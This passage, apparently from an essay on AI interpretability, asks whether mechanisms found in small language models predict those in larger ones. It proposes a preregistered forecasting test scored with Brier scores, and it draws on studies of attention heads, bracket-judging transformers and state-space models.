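*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which a mechanism in one model might correspond to one in another: what it does, when it forms in training, where it is located, how it interacts with other components, and what geometric arrangement it has. Trott tested timing and location on heads that attend to the preceding token, as the first head in the induction circuit does, using nine training runs each of Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads formed after about 2 billion tokens in models of every size, though somewhat earlier and more strongly in the larger ones. Their locations varied much more, so small models would have predicted well when the heads form in larger ones, but predictions of the layer would often have been wrong.

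Relative depth may sometimes be easier to predict. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) studied Mamba models, which are state-space models like Falcon-Mamba, and found a bottleneck about 85% of the way through the layers at every size it tested.

A forecast should also distinguish the presence of a structure from its effect. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes 270 small transformers trained to judge strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. All the models judged such strings almost perfectly, but they disagreed on strings like "())(", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested. The researchers could usually predict which rule a model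 would apply to these unfamiliar strings by looking only at how its attention heads behaved on ordinary ones. The heads that made this possible attended differently to positions where closing brackets already outnumbered opening ones.

Surprisingly, some of these heads worked against the nesting rule, so removing them made the models follow it more. A structure can thus predict a behaviour without producing it. Developers could still use the structure as a warning sign, but deleting it to stop the behaviour might make the behaviour worse.

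Internal changes can precede improvements in performance, which is another reason to try forecasting. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two studies of language models in which attention structures for grammar and for recalling facts formed before performance on those tasks improved. But these structures, like the quiet features in arithmetic models, formed early in a training run, not in smaller finished models.

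### How to run the test

A good test would start before the large model exists. Forecasters could know its planned architecture, size and training data, but would have no access to its weights, activations or answers. They would deposit a dated list of predicted mechanisms with an outside body. For each mechanism, they would state what it does, roughly where it is, what happens when someone removes it, and the probability they assign to the prediction. They might predict, for example, that a direction between 40% and 60% of the way through the layers separates harmful from harmless requests, and that erasing it at least halves refusals.

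Researchers also have to fix the criteria for success in advance, because with enough determination they can find a circuit for almost anything. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers had only ten neurons, counting inputs and output, but 3,209 different circuits met the standard for explaining them. A separate team should check the predictions. Its list of mechanisms to look for could include some invented ones that nobody expects to find, to measure how often the team reports a mechanism that doesn't exist.

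The forecasts also need a simple baseline to beat. One option is to give every known mechanism the same probability of persisting at the same relative depth, equal to the share that persisted across the previous size gap. The baseline should also account for architecture. Venkatesh found that the circuits for three tasks were concentrated in one or two heads in models whose attention heads share some of their parts, but spread over tens or hundreds in models with fully separate heads. If these few models are representative, a forecaster could predict how concentrated a circuit will be from the larger model's architecture, without understanding the smaller model.

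Finally, the checkers should search for important mechanisms that aren't on the list. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?* (2024) found that wide networks learn some features that narrow ones can't capture. The Mamba study reports that 78% of features persisted across model sizes and that the larger models had 14% more features. If both figures applied to the same pair of models, and the small model had 1,000 features, the large one would have 1,140, of which 780 would also be in the small model. Even an accurate list drawn up from the small model would miss the other 360, almost a third of the large model's features.

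### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the mean squared error of the probabilities,

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the forecast probability of mechanism $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the mechanism appears and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that researchers forecast 20 mechanisms at 90% confidence and 14 of them appear. The score is

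$$\frac{14\times(0.9-1)^2+6\times(0.9-0)^2}{20}=\frac{0.14+4.86}{20}=0.25$$

Being right about 14 out of 20 sounds respectable, but someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would also score 0.25. Saying 70% every time would have scored 0.21. If a forecaster gives every mechanism the same probability $p$, and a share $f$ of them appear, the score is

$$f(1-f)+(p-f)^2$$

With $f=0.7$, the first term is 0.21, and no choice of $p$ can reduce it. The second term is the penalty for overconfidence, which is 0.04 in the example. Chance is unlikely to explain why so few mechanisms appeared. If each had a 90% chance of appearing, independently of the others, 14 or fewer would appear only about 1% of the time. However, mechanisms often depend on one another, as an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer, so several can fail to appear for the same reason.

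To do better than 0.21, forecasters have to know which mechanisms are likely to persist. Suppose they give 12 mechanisms a probability of 90% and the other 8 a probability of 40%, and 11 of the first group and 3 of the second appear. The total is again 14, but the score improves to 0.14. Such an improvement over the baseline would be the best evidence that studying the small model had taught them something about the large one.

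The Brier score does not cover mechanisms missing from the list, so the checkers would have to report those separately. For example, they could measure how much of the model's behaviour on a set of safety tests the listed mechanisms do not explain. The tests would have to include unfamiliar inputs as well as ordinary ones. Some of the one-layer bracket models judged unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone, a leftover shortcut that had no visible effect on their training strings.

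### What success and failure would mean

If the forecasts did well and the search found little else, developers would have good reason to start inspecting a similar successor with the old list, though they would still have to check it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the mechanism might have changed with scale, the checkers might have missed it, or the original description of the small model might have been wrong. Testing the same forecasts on a second small model, trained from different starting weights, would help to distinguish these explanations, since failure there as well would mean that scale was not the cause.

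Predicting correctly across one gap in size doesn't guarantee predicting correctly across the next. A researcher who studied the 1-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla could have correctly predicted that the 7-billion version would have no working circuit for choosing letters, but the same prediction would have been wrong for the 70-billion version. One-layer bracket models never learned the nesting rule and two-layer models often did, but three-layer models leaned towards it less than two-layer models. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' artificial tasks, the best learning rate barely changed up to a width of 8,192, then shifted abruptly. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), which supplied some of the best evidence for shared circuits, warns that tasks too hard for small models may show different trends.

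Ghosh and colleagues also explain why it isn't enough to know that models approach some common limit. Near the best setting, loss increases with the square of the error in the setting. If the best setting at width $n$ differs from its limit by about $n^{-\beta}$, using it in a very large model increases the loss by about $n^{-2\beta}$. They prove that tuning on a small model saves computation only if this increase shrinks faster than the gap in loss between the small model and the large one. Similarly, even if all models were converging on a single set of mechanisms, today's models would be a poor guide to the next generation if they were still far from it and approaching it slowly. Estimating the speed of convergence would take forecasts across several gaps in model size with the training methods held fixed, and developers of frontier models seldom hold them fixed for long.
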